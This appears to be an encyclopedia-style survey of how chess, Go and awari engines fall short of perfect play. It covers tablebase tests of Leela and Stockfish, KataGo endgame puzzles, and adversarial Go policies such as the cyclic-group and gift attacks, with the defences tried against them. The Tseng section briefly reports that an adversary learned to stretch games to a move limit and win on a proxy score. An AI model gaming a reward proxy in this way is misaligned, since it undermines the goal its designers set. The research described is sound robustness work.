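*Useful data*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, reports an experiment in which a development version of Stockfish 10 played with and without tablebases, which give perfect information for all positions with up to six pieces. With ten seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, the tablebases added about 20 Elo. With six times as much time, they added about 11, and 71% of the games were draws. The gain could be small because Stockfish already handled most such endings correctly or because it mishandled them in too few games to matter much, and the match score alone is not enough to tell which.

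Chess and Go have no perfect player whose rating could mark the top of the scale. Jones had one for small Hex boards, and Neumann and Gros had one for Connect Four, so ratings in those games show how far a player is from perfection. Even a perfect chess player would mark the top less definitely, because if chess is a draw, that player's rating would depend on whether it simplified positions or set its opponents difficult problems.

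## Comparison with perfect play in solved positions

Perfect play provides a fixed standard for judging engines, which matches between them do not, but it is known only for chess positions with few pieces, a special kind of Go endgame and some smaller games. In those positions, researchers can count how often an engine's move gives up a win or a draw.

Games that engines play against themselves prove that they make mistakes. Haque, Husna and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that both colours win games when AlphaZero-type programs play themselves. With perfect play, every game from the starting position would have the same result. But the games do not show which moves were wrong.

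### Counting mistakes

In chess, the exact values come from tablebases. The free Syzygy tablebases cover every legal position with seven or fewer pieces, counting kings and pawns, including 423,836,835,667,331 distinct positions with exactly seven. They take up 18.4 terabytes, according to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. In the longest of the seven-piece endings, Black can hold out for 1,034 plies before White makes a winning capture.

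To test an engine, an experimenter looks up the game value of every legal move in a position and checks whether the engine chose one with the best value. Suppose White has 12 legal moves, of which 3 keep a win, 8 lead to a draw and 1 loses. Any of the 3 winning moves is correct, even if it takes longer to win, and the other 9 are mistakes. Lost positions are useless for this test because every move loses.

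This count measures how often the evaluation leads to a wrong move, which is narrower than measuring its accuracy. An engine might score a won position as nearly level and still choose a winning move because it scores the other moves lower. The count also misses cases where an engine keeps choosing winning moves without making progress toward a win.

### Leela in endings with three and four pieces

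Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on every distinct position in nine three- and four-piece endings, except those in which all moves have the same value. They used two networks from the same training run. The weak one, from soon after training began, had a self-play rating of 1717, and the strong one 3062. Haque's (2021) thesis of the same title also gives the counts for larger searches. The table shows the strong network's mistakes in the four-piece endings.

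| Ending (each side also has a king) | Positions | Network alone | 400 simulations | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
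| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |
| Total | 20,633,233 | 47,581 | 714 | 249 | 89 |

Without search, the strong network made a mistake in about one in 430 positions. A search of 400 simulations removed more than 98% of those mistakes, and each further doubling of the simulations removed about two thirds of the remaining mistakes. With three pieces on the board, 400 simulations were enough for perfect play.

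The weak network made about 2.1 million mistakes without search, or one in every ten positions. With 1,600 simulations it still made 79,991, more than the strong network made without search. In these endings, as in Braun's matches, a large search did not fully make up for a weak network.

Haque also sorted the positions by decision depth, which for a won position is the number of plies to mate with best play. For a drawn position, it is the number of plies to mate after the losing move that holds out longest. Without search, the strong network's error rate was highest at depths that few positions share, even when the mate was close. The network may have seen few such positions in training, but Haque did not count them. In queen against rook, by contrast, a search of 400 simulations corrected every mistake at shallow depths and left only some of the deeper ones.

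Draws were a particular problem in queen against rook, where almost every position is won for one side or the other. The network alone went wrong in 2% of the few drawn positions, compared with 0.15% of the won ones.

### Five pieces

Haque's thesis adds one five-piece ending, king, queen and rook against king and queen. In a random sample of 1% of its positions, 683,022 won and 147,694 drawn positions had moves with different values. The table compares the strong network's mistake rates in per cent.

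| Simulations | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0092 | 0.2306 | 1.8573 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034 | 0.0857 |
| 800 | 0 | 0.0012 | 0.0516 |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0278 |

The network alone erred eight times as often with five pieces as with four, and with 1,600 simulations it erred about 65 times as often. Search therefore helped much less in the larger ending. Some of the increase is due to the choice of ending. Haque picked this one because it contains positions that are difficult for humans, and other five-piece endings may be easier. Drawn positions were again harder than won ones. With 1,600 simulations, Leela misplayed about one draw in 950 and one win in 9,000.

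A long win is not always hard to start. In the position with the longest win in this ending, mate takes 131 plies. Two of White's king moves win, one draws and one loses. The network without search chose a winning move, and the search kept that move throughout.

### A pawn race that search got wrong

When the policy network suggests a bad move, the value network usually corrects the error. In one queen ending, the policy network gave a drawing move a probability of 0.107 and the winning move 0.097. The value network, on its scale from −1 to +1, rated the position at 0.007 after the drawing move and 0.348 after the winning move, so the search switched to the winning move after a few simulations.

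In a few positions, the network's first choice was right and the search replaced it with a mistake. In one of them, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7, and it is White's move. Advancing the pawn to d4 wins, while Kb3 only draws.

After d4, both sides advance their pawns. White promotes first, Black promotes one ply later, and it is White's turn. White's new queen then gives three checks, the last on the 15th ply from a1 along the first rank. The black king has to step aside, and White takes the queen behind it. If White starts with the king move instead, Black promotes first and White's checks come too late.

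| | d4 (wins) | Kb3 (draws) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the policy network | 0.356 | 0.348 |
| Value after the move | 0.105 | 0.146 |
| The same as an expected score | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Without search, Leela plays d4, because its probability is slightly higher than that of Kb3. In a search, the two moves have almost the same exploration term if they have the same number of visits, so their average values decide between them. The value network rates both moves as a little better than a draw, but it rates Kb3, the wrong move, higher. The first positions after d4 don't correct this, because the network also scores them as close to a draw. Leela still chose Kb3 at 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations.

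After around 1,500 simulations, the sum of the average and exploration term for d4 permanently overtook the sums for the other moves, and the search began to visit d4 more often. By about 2,200, it was reaching positions where White wins the queen. The network rates those positions above 0.99, so the average for d4 jumped. From about 2,700 simulations, Leela played d4. A 17-ply minimax search would reach the capture of the queen, regardless of how its evaluation function scored the race before that.

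In another ending, the policy and the search were both wrong. White has a king on c4 and a pawn on c7, and Black has a king on a5 and a rook on b4, which is giving check. Two king moves win, and the value network rated them at 0.850 and 0.386. A third only draws, but the network rated it higher than both, at 0.914. Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to switch to a winning move. The rating of 0.386 for a forced win would not have mattered if the network had rated the drawing move even lower.

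The longest-lasting error of this kind came from the five-piece ending. White has a king on d5, a queen on g1 and a rook on e7 against a king on a8 and a queen on f5, which is giving check. White can win by interposing the rook on e5 or by moving the king to d4. The policy network ranked the rook move first, and so did the search for its first 36 simulations. A drawing king move then led, and later another drawing move, which had the most visits from 3,753 to 80,187 simulations. The search settled on Kd4 only after that. Haque classes this as a local case of the lookahead pathology that theory predicts.

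Haque lists every position in which the network was right and the searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations were all wrong. There are 19 in the four-piece endings, about one in a million positions, and 27 in the five-piece sample, about one in 31,000. These searches are small. At the 40,000 positions a second that cp4space gives for Leela, it would solve the pawn race in less than a tenth of a second and correct the longest-lasting error in about two seconds. More search can therefore make a strong engine's move worse, but in every case that Haque followed further, a still larger search found a winning move.

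### Stockfish and Leela on the same positions

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, by Sadmine, Husna and Müller, compares Stockfish 15.1 with Leela on 17 endings, using every position in the three- and four-piece endings and 1% samples of the five-piece ones. The paper describes both engines in the main comparison as playing from their networks without search. Stockfish has no policy network, so it must have chosen its moves by comparing evaluations one ply ahead or by running a very short search.

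| Mistakes without search | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| All won positions | 1.47% | 1.32% |
| All drawn positions | 1.67% | 1.07% |
| Rook against rook, won | 1.63% | 0.23% |
| Queen against rook, drawn | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Queen and rook against pawn, won | 0.26% | 1.14% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn, drawn | 7.5% | 3.55% |

Leela did better overall and in most four-piece endings, but Stockfish did better in most five-piece endings. Some of Stockfish's mistakes look strange. With queen and rook against pawn, White could capture the pawn in 87% of the won positions that Stockfish misplayed, compared with 57.5% of those it played correctly.

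The settings make the comparison hard to interpret. To give the engines similar strength, Sadmine and colleagues set both to a rating of 2850, the highest they found available for Stockfish. According to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, the rating option, UCI_Elo, has an effect only when the user also switches on another option, UCI_LimitStrength, which is off by default. When both are on, Stockfish converts the rating into a skill level, and at reduced levels it deliberately plays a weaker move with a certain probability, according to the developers' notes in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019).

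The study does not report whether the second option was on. If it was, an unknown share of Stockfish's mistakes came from that option rather than from its evaluation. If it was off, the setting did nothing, and Stockfish played at full strength apart from the lack of search. The Leela network was not strong. In queen against queen, it made 21,396 mistakes, compared with 3,075 for the strong network in Haque's experiment on nearly the same positions. The error rates therefore don't show how either engine performs at its best.

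Sadmine and colleagues then let both engines search up to 400 positions in the four sets where their results had clearly differed. Both made far fewer mistakes, and Leela stayed ahead by a smaller margin. However, giving both engines the same number of positions favours Leela, because its network takes much longer to evaluate each one.

### KataGo against an exact solver

Go has no tablebases because its late positions are too varied to list. The board fills with stones as the game goes on, whereas captures simplify a chess game. Exact values are still available for Go endings in which safe stones divide the undecided parts of the board into separate areas.

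Husna and Müller (2025) used a solver for such endings in *Analysing KATAGO*. The solver first identifies the stones and territory that are already settled, then searches each remaining area separately to calculate what the area is worth and how much each possible move improves the position, which is called the move's incentive. A move is optimal if its incentive is at least as good as all the others. If no move meets this condition, a minimax search decides between the best candidates. Searching the areas separately allows the solver to handle endings that take more than 60 moves to play out.

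Even a small misjudgement of the areas can lose a close game. Suppose three areas remain, worth 3, 2 and 1 points to whoever plays there first. A player who starts with the largest gains 3, loses 2 and gains 1, ending 2 points ahead. A player who starts with the middle one gains 2, loses 3 and gains 1, ending level. That 2-point difference is enough to lose a game that perfect play would win by half a point.

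The main test consisted of 22 problems from Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*. In each, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. Usually only one or two moves win. Husna and Müller also used versions of the same problems with clearer boundaries between areas, because the solver needs them. They made two easier sets by playing out some of these problems and simplified versions of another. The table gives the average success of a strong KataGo network over five runs.

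| Set | Positions | Network alone | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Problems with clearer boundaries | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfectly played games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Positions from simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier partly because many of their positions have 4 to 10 winning moves, and partly because fewer points remain in dispute as a game goes on.

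Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. With a weak network, success on the hard problems rose steadily to about 60%, roughly the strong network's rate with no search. With the strong network, success rose at first and then fell. They concluded that in several of the endings KataGo found a correct move more or less by chance, even with a large search. With only 22 problems, each mistake lowers the score by 4.5 percentage points, so the decline may be partly noise. In a later overview, Haque and colleagues describe the same results more cautiously, as small and inconsistent improvements.

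In two of the problems, the evaluation stayed wrong through searches of more than 200,000 visits. In the first, problem C.3, the only winning move is K1. The policy network gave K1 a probability of about 10%, less than it gave each of three losing moves. The search never chose K1, and after about 25,600 visits, almost all further visits went to a losing move. It estimated White's winning chances at about 30–34%, although White wins by force.

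That estimate might still be right as an expected score, because KataGo learns to predict the results of games between copies of itself. If it cannot play this ending correctly, White may win only a third of such games from this position. Playing those games would test this.

Problem C.11, in the version with clearer boundaries, has four winning moves. After 1,600 visits KataGo began to choose one of them, P9. With more visits, the value of P9 fell and the search switched to C5, which loses. KataGo estimated high winning chances after every move it considered, including the losing ones. These estimates did not reliably distinguish winning moves from losing ones, so extra visits mostly changed which erroneous estimate was highest.

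Husna and Müller suggest that KataGo has trouble with long corridors, narrow passages that the two sides close off one move at a time. Several corridors may differ only slightly in value, and the order in which the players enter them can decide the game. They think the network has not learned the relative values of these moves correctly, and they found that it often chooses a simple capture worth slightly less. They did not run experiments detailed enough to confirm the cause.

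The training target may also contribute. KataGo's value network mainly predicts who will win, and a slightly inferior move that still wins doesn't change the result. In 345 positions from the simplified problem, KataGo with 100 visits always chose a winning move but chose a move with the best incentive only 74% of the time. Endings in which any mistake loses the game require finer distinctions between moves.

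Husna and Müller also had KataGo play against the solver from positions in the perfectly played games. KataGo kept the win in 109 of 120 games, or 90.8%. (They give its search as 500 visits per move, while the overview gives 100.) It won every game from the simplified problem. The 120 starting positions came from only nine problems, and many were successive positions from the same game, so the 11 losses may come from errors in just a few areas. The win rate is lower than the 98.3% for single moves because one mistake anywhere in a game can lose it.

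### Awari programs that experts thought nearly perfect

A full solution lets researchers check moves from any stage of a real game. In *Awari Is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) computed the best moves for all 889,063,398,406 reachable positions of awari (also called Oware). The calculation took 51 hours on 144 processors and showed that the game is a draw with perfect play.

They then checked the eight games that the programs Softwari and Marvin had played for the title at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. Observers had expected both programs to play almost perfectly, but Softwari chose a correct move 87% of the time and Marvin 82%. Some of the wrong moves came from the programs' prepared openings, as early as the third move. Human experts had also been wrong about the opening. They had thought that Black had only one non-losing reply to the usual first move, but two others also draw.

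These figures are based on a stricter standard than the chess tests. Romein and Bal counted a move as wrong if it led to fewer captured stones than possible, even if it didn't change who won. On average, each program lost about a quarter of a stone per move. Romein and Bal estimated that at that rate, either program would lose to the database by about 27 stones to 21.

Many of the mistakes changed the result. The first game contained five wrong moves. Black's first mistake gave White a winning position. White then made two mistakes, the first returning the game to a draw and the second giving Black a winning position. Black's next mistake made the game a draw again, and another lost it. In the last game, Marvin made 13 wrong moves and still won.

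Both programs had databases that let them play perfectly once 34 or fewer of the 48 stones remained, so the games stopped at that point. All the mistakes came earlier, when the programs had to rely on their opening books, search and evaluation, so a test confined to the solved endings would have missed them.

### How far solved endings represent whole games

Whole games of chess and Go still cannot be checked against perfect play. The solved seven-piece positions make up roughly one in $10^{30}$ of all legal chess positions. Mistakes became more frequent as Haque added pieces, but results for three, four and five pieces are not enough to estimate the mistake rate in the middlegame, where the engine also has more moves to choose from and is further from any exact result.

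Complete tablebases also contain many positions that sensible play never produces. Haque's tests gave each of these the same weight as a position that arises in thousands of games. The Connect Four check had the same problem when it used random positions, and its results changed when Neumann and Gros used positions from training games instead. An engine's error rate over a whole tablebase could therefore be higher or lower than its error rate in the endings it reaches in play.

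In matches, tablebases now make almost no difference to Stockfish. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the gain from six-piece tablebases fell from about 20 Elo in fast games with Stockfish 10 to 2.7 Elo by version 15. In *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, Uski quotes a 50,000-game test of version 17.1 from Stockfish's documentation, in which the engine with tablebases finished 1.26 Elo ahead, with a margin of error of 1.46. Newer versions probably play these endings better without help, though other changes, such as different openings, may account for part of the decline. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (Ajedrecista, 2026), one user argues that the networks' training data already included tablebase results.

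Ajedrecista also gives an example from a ten-piece ending, which has too many pieces for the tablebases. Only Bh3 appears to hold the draw for White. Stockfish 18, with access to five-piece tablebases, chose that move and scored the position at 0.00 up to depth 92. The score dropped as low as −0.30 at depth 93 and returned to 0.00 at depth 94. The search took more than six minutes to recover, but its chosen move never changed. If the position is a draw, the deeper search temporarily made the evaluation less accurate without leading to a worse move, so counting wrong moves would have missed the error.

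Larger tablebases make it possible to test more positions from real games. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial eight-piece tablebase that Lichess released in February 2026. It covers positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so neither can promote without a capture first. These make up 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that players and engines reach. One such position comes from a 1976 game between Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi that ended in a draw. The tablebase shows a win for White, which Lichess calls tricky to find even with an engine's help.

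## Adversarial experiments: opponents trained to exploit a Go engine

An adversarial test looks for the situations that an engine handles worst, whereas tablebases and endgame problems test it on positions chosen without regard to its particular weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The program won over 97% of its games against KataGo at settings well above human strength, even though it loses to amateurs.

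### Training against a frozen copy of KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained their program, the adversary, much as KataGo was trained, except that its opponent was a copy of KataGo that did not learn. The adversary's value network therefore learned to estimate the expected score against KataGo, not against another copy of itself as KataGo's value network does.

The researchers also changed the adversary's search to draw the opponent's moves from KataGo's policy network, whereas MCTS normally looks for the opponent's best replies. The adversary could therefore choose a plan that a beginner would refute, as long as KataGo was unlikely to. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights, so it had less access than anyone who downloads KataGo.

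An adversary that starts with random weights almost always loses to a strong KataGo, so it has few wins to learn from. The group therefore first trained the adversary against a version from early in KataGo's training, and switched to a stronger version whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary could beat the strongest well-tested network of the time, they gave KataGo more and more visits, up to 131,072 per move. The adversary used 600 visits per move and a much smaller network, with 6 blocks of layers compared with KataGo's 40.

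### Winning by passing

The group's first adversary trained only against KataGo without search, using 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of its games. It secured a small area in one corner, left stray stones across the rest of the board, and passed as soon as KataGo did, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points.

The trick depends on the scoring rule, which counts an empty region for a player only if no opposing stones border it. Suppose Black, the adversary, has 25 stones and 41 empty points in the corner. White has 60 stones around a region of 200 empty points, in which Black has 35 stray stones. If White captured those stones, White would have 295 points to Black's 66. But if both players pass first, the 200 empty points border both colours and count for neither. Black then wins with 25 + 41 + 35 = 101 points to White's 66.5, which is 60 plus a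 komi of 6.5. The scoring program removes stray stones from areas that the owner could not lose even by passing every turn, but KataGo passed before its area was that secure.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, object that the adversary would lose under realistic scoring, because human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on these rules, and that they had switched off its optional features for playing by human conventions. The objection is fair as a point about Go skill, but KataGo's evaluation should still predict results under the rules in force. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value network put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its final move, but KataGo won only 3. The adversary's value network put the adversary's chances at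 98.6%, close to its actual score of 98.8%. A network can therefore learn to judge these positions, but KataGo's self-play had probably included nothing like them.

A search of 32 visits was enough to defeat the passing attack. Wang and colleagues also blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass while it had legal moves outside its own secure territory, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. A new adversary trained against this modified KataGo found a weakness that search does not remove.

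### How the ring forms

The new adversary wins by capturing a cyclic group, a chain of KataGo's stones that loops around and connects to itself. Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which KataGo plays Black and searches 1,600 visits per move.

1. White, the adversary, opens with poor moves. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances passes 90% before move 10, and a strong human with Black would also have a large advantage.
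2. At move 20, White begins a small group in one quarter of the board that is dead by normal standards, meaning that Black should be able to capture it. Elsewhere White plays near the edges, and Black gains control of the centre.
3. From move 74, White uses the dead stones as bait. Over more than 100 moves, Black's stones close into a ring around them, while White gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
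4. Until White's move 189, Black can save the ring with a straightforward move and win by a huge margin. Someone who has played for a few months might find it.
5. KataGo plays elsewhere, White plays move 189, and the ring can no longer escape. The game continues for another 109 moves, but Black has no way to make up the loss.

In most of these games, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% until shortly before the capture. The estimate often collapses one move before the ring is captured, too late to save the stones. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less confident. In one game, KataGo's estimate swung back and forth between moves 248 and 272, during a fight over repeated captures of a single stone, before it settled on a predicted loss.

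The margins are large because the adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the group's collection of sample games, includes six wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, by 89.5 to 167.5 points, and two losses, by 127.5 and 282.5 points. By contrast, the endgame puzzles that KataGo failed were decided by half a point.

These results also put a lower limit on how far KataGo is from perfect play. With a komi of 6.5 there are no draws, so perfect play wins with one of the two colours. A perfect player playing each colour equally often would therefore score at least 50% against any opponent. With 4,096 visits, KataGo scored 2.7% against the adversary, a shortfall of at least 47 percentage points. In game theory, a player's exploitability is the largest shortfall that any opponent can cause, so an adversary's win rate puts a lower limit on it.

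### Why the network misjudges rings

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts a group's liberties, the empty points next to it, by passing information along the chain of stones. If the chain formed a ring, the information would keep circling and the network would count the same liberties several times, so the group would look very safe.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape matters by changing the colour of one stone. This broke the ring but altered the score by at most one point and left the best moves the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The group traced the difference to a few parts of one later layer of the network. Training KataGo on cyclic positions changed those parts in much the same way as breaking the ring did. These findings support the view that the network treats rings as a special case, but they do not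 establish that it counts liberties twice.

KataGo's value network is trained to predict the results of self-play, and even an accurate prediction can differ from the game value. Wang and colleagues built a position by hand in which Black has several disconnected groups and can win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two of the groups, Black connects them, and otherwise Black connects any two. Eventually Black surrounds and captures a large white group. When KataGo played itself from this position, Black lost 40% of the games. A value network that predicted those games perfectly would give Black an expected score of 0.6 in a position that Black can always win.

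### More visits as a remedy

The cyclic adversary's win rate falls as KataGo searches more, but it remains high even at extreme settings.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are based on only 50 games and have margins of error of 10 to 15 percentage points, so the difference between them could be chance. The drop from 97% is real, but some of it may reflect a weaker attack. The adversary's search predicted KataGo's moves as though KataGo didn't search, and those predictions become less accurate as KataGo searches more. An earlier version of the adversary did better when it simulated KataGo's search in full, which takes far more computation.

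To test whether more search improves KataGo's judgement, the group took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. KataGo chose a winning move in two of these positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000. The adversary in those games had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. The final adversary, which had trained against KataGo with much more search, set its traps earlier. In its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 for the earlier version. The group then gave KataGo 1 billion visits in five positions that it had misplayed with 1 million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

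Even this much search can fail because MCTS is slow to find a refutation that both networks underrate. Until a line reaches the capture, the value network scores almost every position as a near-certain win for KataGo, so the move that saves the ring scores no higher than one that ignores the danger. A few seconds of search corrected every error in the chess endings that Haque followed, whereas here 10 million visits already take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

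### Other engines and a human attacker

The cyclic adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, though it had never trained against either engine. These rates are low, but its search was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than its opponent's, and even the best humans almost never beat either engine.

A person can carry out the attack more flexibly than the trained adversary. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the group and a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the strategy without a computer. The attacker places a group for KataGo to surround, encloses the resulting ring, and makes its capture certain before KataGo defends. The attacker must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo with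 no connection to the group. He also won after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. In separate games he beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against several more engines.

### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the cyclic attack under way. Wu selected the positions by hand and added similar ones where the ring had a different number of liberties. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against the new KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks, and its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but built them along the side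 of the board instead of in the corner.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after another year of training, along with two others. One was repeated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the result. The other was a new type of network, a vision transformer. The table shows how often the attackers won.

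| Version under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 4,096 | 59% |
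| After nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic, no retraining | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not use rings, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones in a place where KataGo would then have to capture one stone back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position, so one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this sacrifice although its network has an input that marks such forbidden moves, and although it would gain nothing even if the recapture were legal.

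While training the gift adversary, Tseng and colleagues also had trouble with a proxy for winning, the score on the board when a game was stopped at 900 moves. The adversary learned to prolong many games to this limit, where it could win on a score that might not have held if play had continued. When the group counted games that reached the limit as losses, the share of such games fell from 59% to 22%. It fell to zero only after they penalized reaching the limit more than the worst ordinary defeat.

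In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the gift attack and the December cyclic attack to the engine's training. By May, the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero, and the cyclic attack's at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues then trained a new cyclic adversary that wins 75% of its games, using only 293 more days of computation on a V100 graphics processor, compared with about 41,500 for KataGo. Training on examples of an attack works well against that attack but poorly against variations of it, even variations that a human would consider essentially the same.

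Nine rounds of training had the same limitation, as the final version of KataGo beat every earlier adversary in the series but the next one could still capture rings. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the version from before the nine rounds won 66% of its games against the final one, a lead of about 115 Elo. However, the separately trained adversary's drop from 81% to 4% suggests that the defence made attacks that survive deep search harder to find. Producing the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to beat them, which limited how many attacks the series could cover.

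Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer from scratch through self-play to test whether KataGo's convolutional network caused its weakness to the cyclic attack. Each layer of a convolutional network mostly combines information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that this might lead KataGo to learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that theirs reached the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits, but it was just as vulnerable to the cyclic attack, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a network plays only against an opponent with the same blind spots. The transformer also became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it trained, even though its Elo rating rose.

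Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger type of network that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures cheating by AI agents, uses KataGo version 1.18.2 with a network of the older design that Tseng and colleagues tested. The win rates in the table do not apply to later networks, because a few months of training were enough to stop particular attacks in 2024.

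### Two meaningless stones

Lan and colleagues searched directly for positions that KataGo misjudges, whereas an adversary has to steer the game into one. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that make no difference to who is winning, usually inside territory one side already controls. They used KataGo with 800 simulations to check that the extra stones were harmless. The attack succeeded if the engine under test had judged the original position correctly but now misjudged the winning chances by at least 50 percentage points, or chose a move that reduced its own chances by at least that much.

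The table shows the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in which they found at least one position that misled KataGo.

| KataGo's simulations | Wrong estimate, up to two stones | Bad move, one stone | Bad move, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 21% | 68% |

In one example, KataGo finds the move that kills a large white group in the original position. With the two extra stones on the board, it saves four of its own stones instead. Three amateur players could quickly confirm in 90% of 100 sampled cases that the added stones were meaningless. They recognised every bad move by a network without search as a mistake, but only 70% of the bad moves by engines with search.

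These percentages are the share of games in which at least one of about 600,000 altered positions produced a failure, not error rates. The largest search used only 50 simulations, fewer than Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo needs to surpass humans. They also object that the network sees the recent moves, which in these positions include a pointless one by KataGo itself. Lan and colleagues found evidence for part of this explanation. The network relied heavily on the last move, and when they averaged its suggestions over two orders of the same moves, the attack's success rate with one added stone fell from 84% to 58%. They acknowledge that they cannot steer an engine into the positions they found.

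### Is KataGo superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong that Tseng and colleagues cite, makes this claim because strong humans can beat the strongest engines. The usual reply is that ordinary opponents never reach the positions in which the engines fail.

The evidence that KataGo is superhuman comes from games against opponents who try to play well. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. From matches between engines, Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo overtakes the best human at around 128 visits and leads by over 600 Elo at 512 visits, which corresponds to an expected score of about 97%. But this estimate assumes that strength is transitive, and the adversary is a counterexample. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet it loses to a novice. It ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's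 grade, after more than 2,300 games on KGS. Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games are just as far from what the ratings predict.

Cyclic groups are rare in normal play. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weakness with these groups before their program found it. However, an opponent can produce these positions using legal moves that a person can learn. Even in each of ten games that the adversary lost, it got KataGo to form a ring or a ring with one stone missing.

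Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard called human robustness. An engine is human-robust if a person of ordinary skill, taking over its decisions at certain moments, could not consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. An observer who knows everything about the game chooses those moments. None of the versions they tested meets this standard, because an amateur who took over at the right moment could capture the stones inside the ring.

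The two sides therefore disagree partly about which opponents should count. Suppose KataGo scores 99% against professionals who play normally and 7%, as in Pelrine's 15 games, against those who use the attack. If a tenth of its opponents used the attack, KataGo would still average about 90%, which is superhuman, though each opponent who used it could expect to win. The average would fall below 50% only if more than half of the opponents used the attack.

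## Engines in use: positions they misjudge and the repairs

Since the first chess programs, players and programmers have collected positions that engines handle badly. In some, the engine is wrong about who is winning and needs a better evaluation or search. In others, its evaluation correctly identifies the winning side but doesn't favor moves that finish the game, so the engine needs some way to choose between winning moves.

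### Losses pushed beyond the search depth

A chess engine that searches to a fixed depth can overlook an unavoidable loss by inserting moves that delay it past that depth. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called this the horizon effect and traced it to how the evaluation function interacts with the rule for ending the search.

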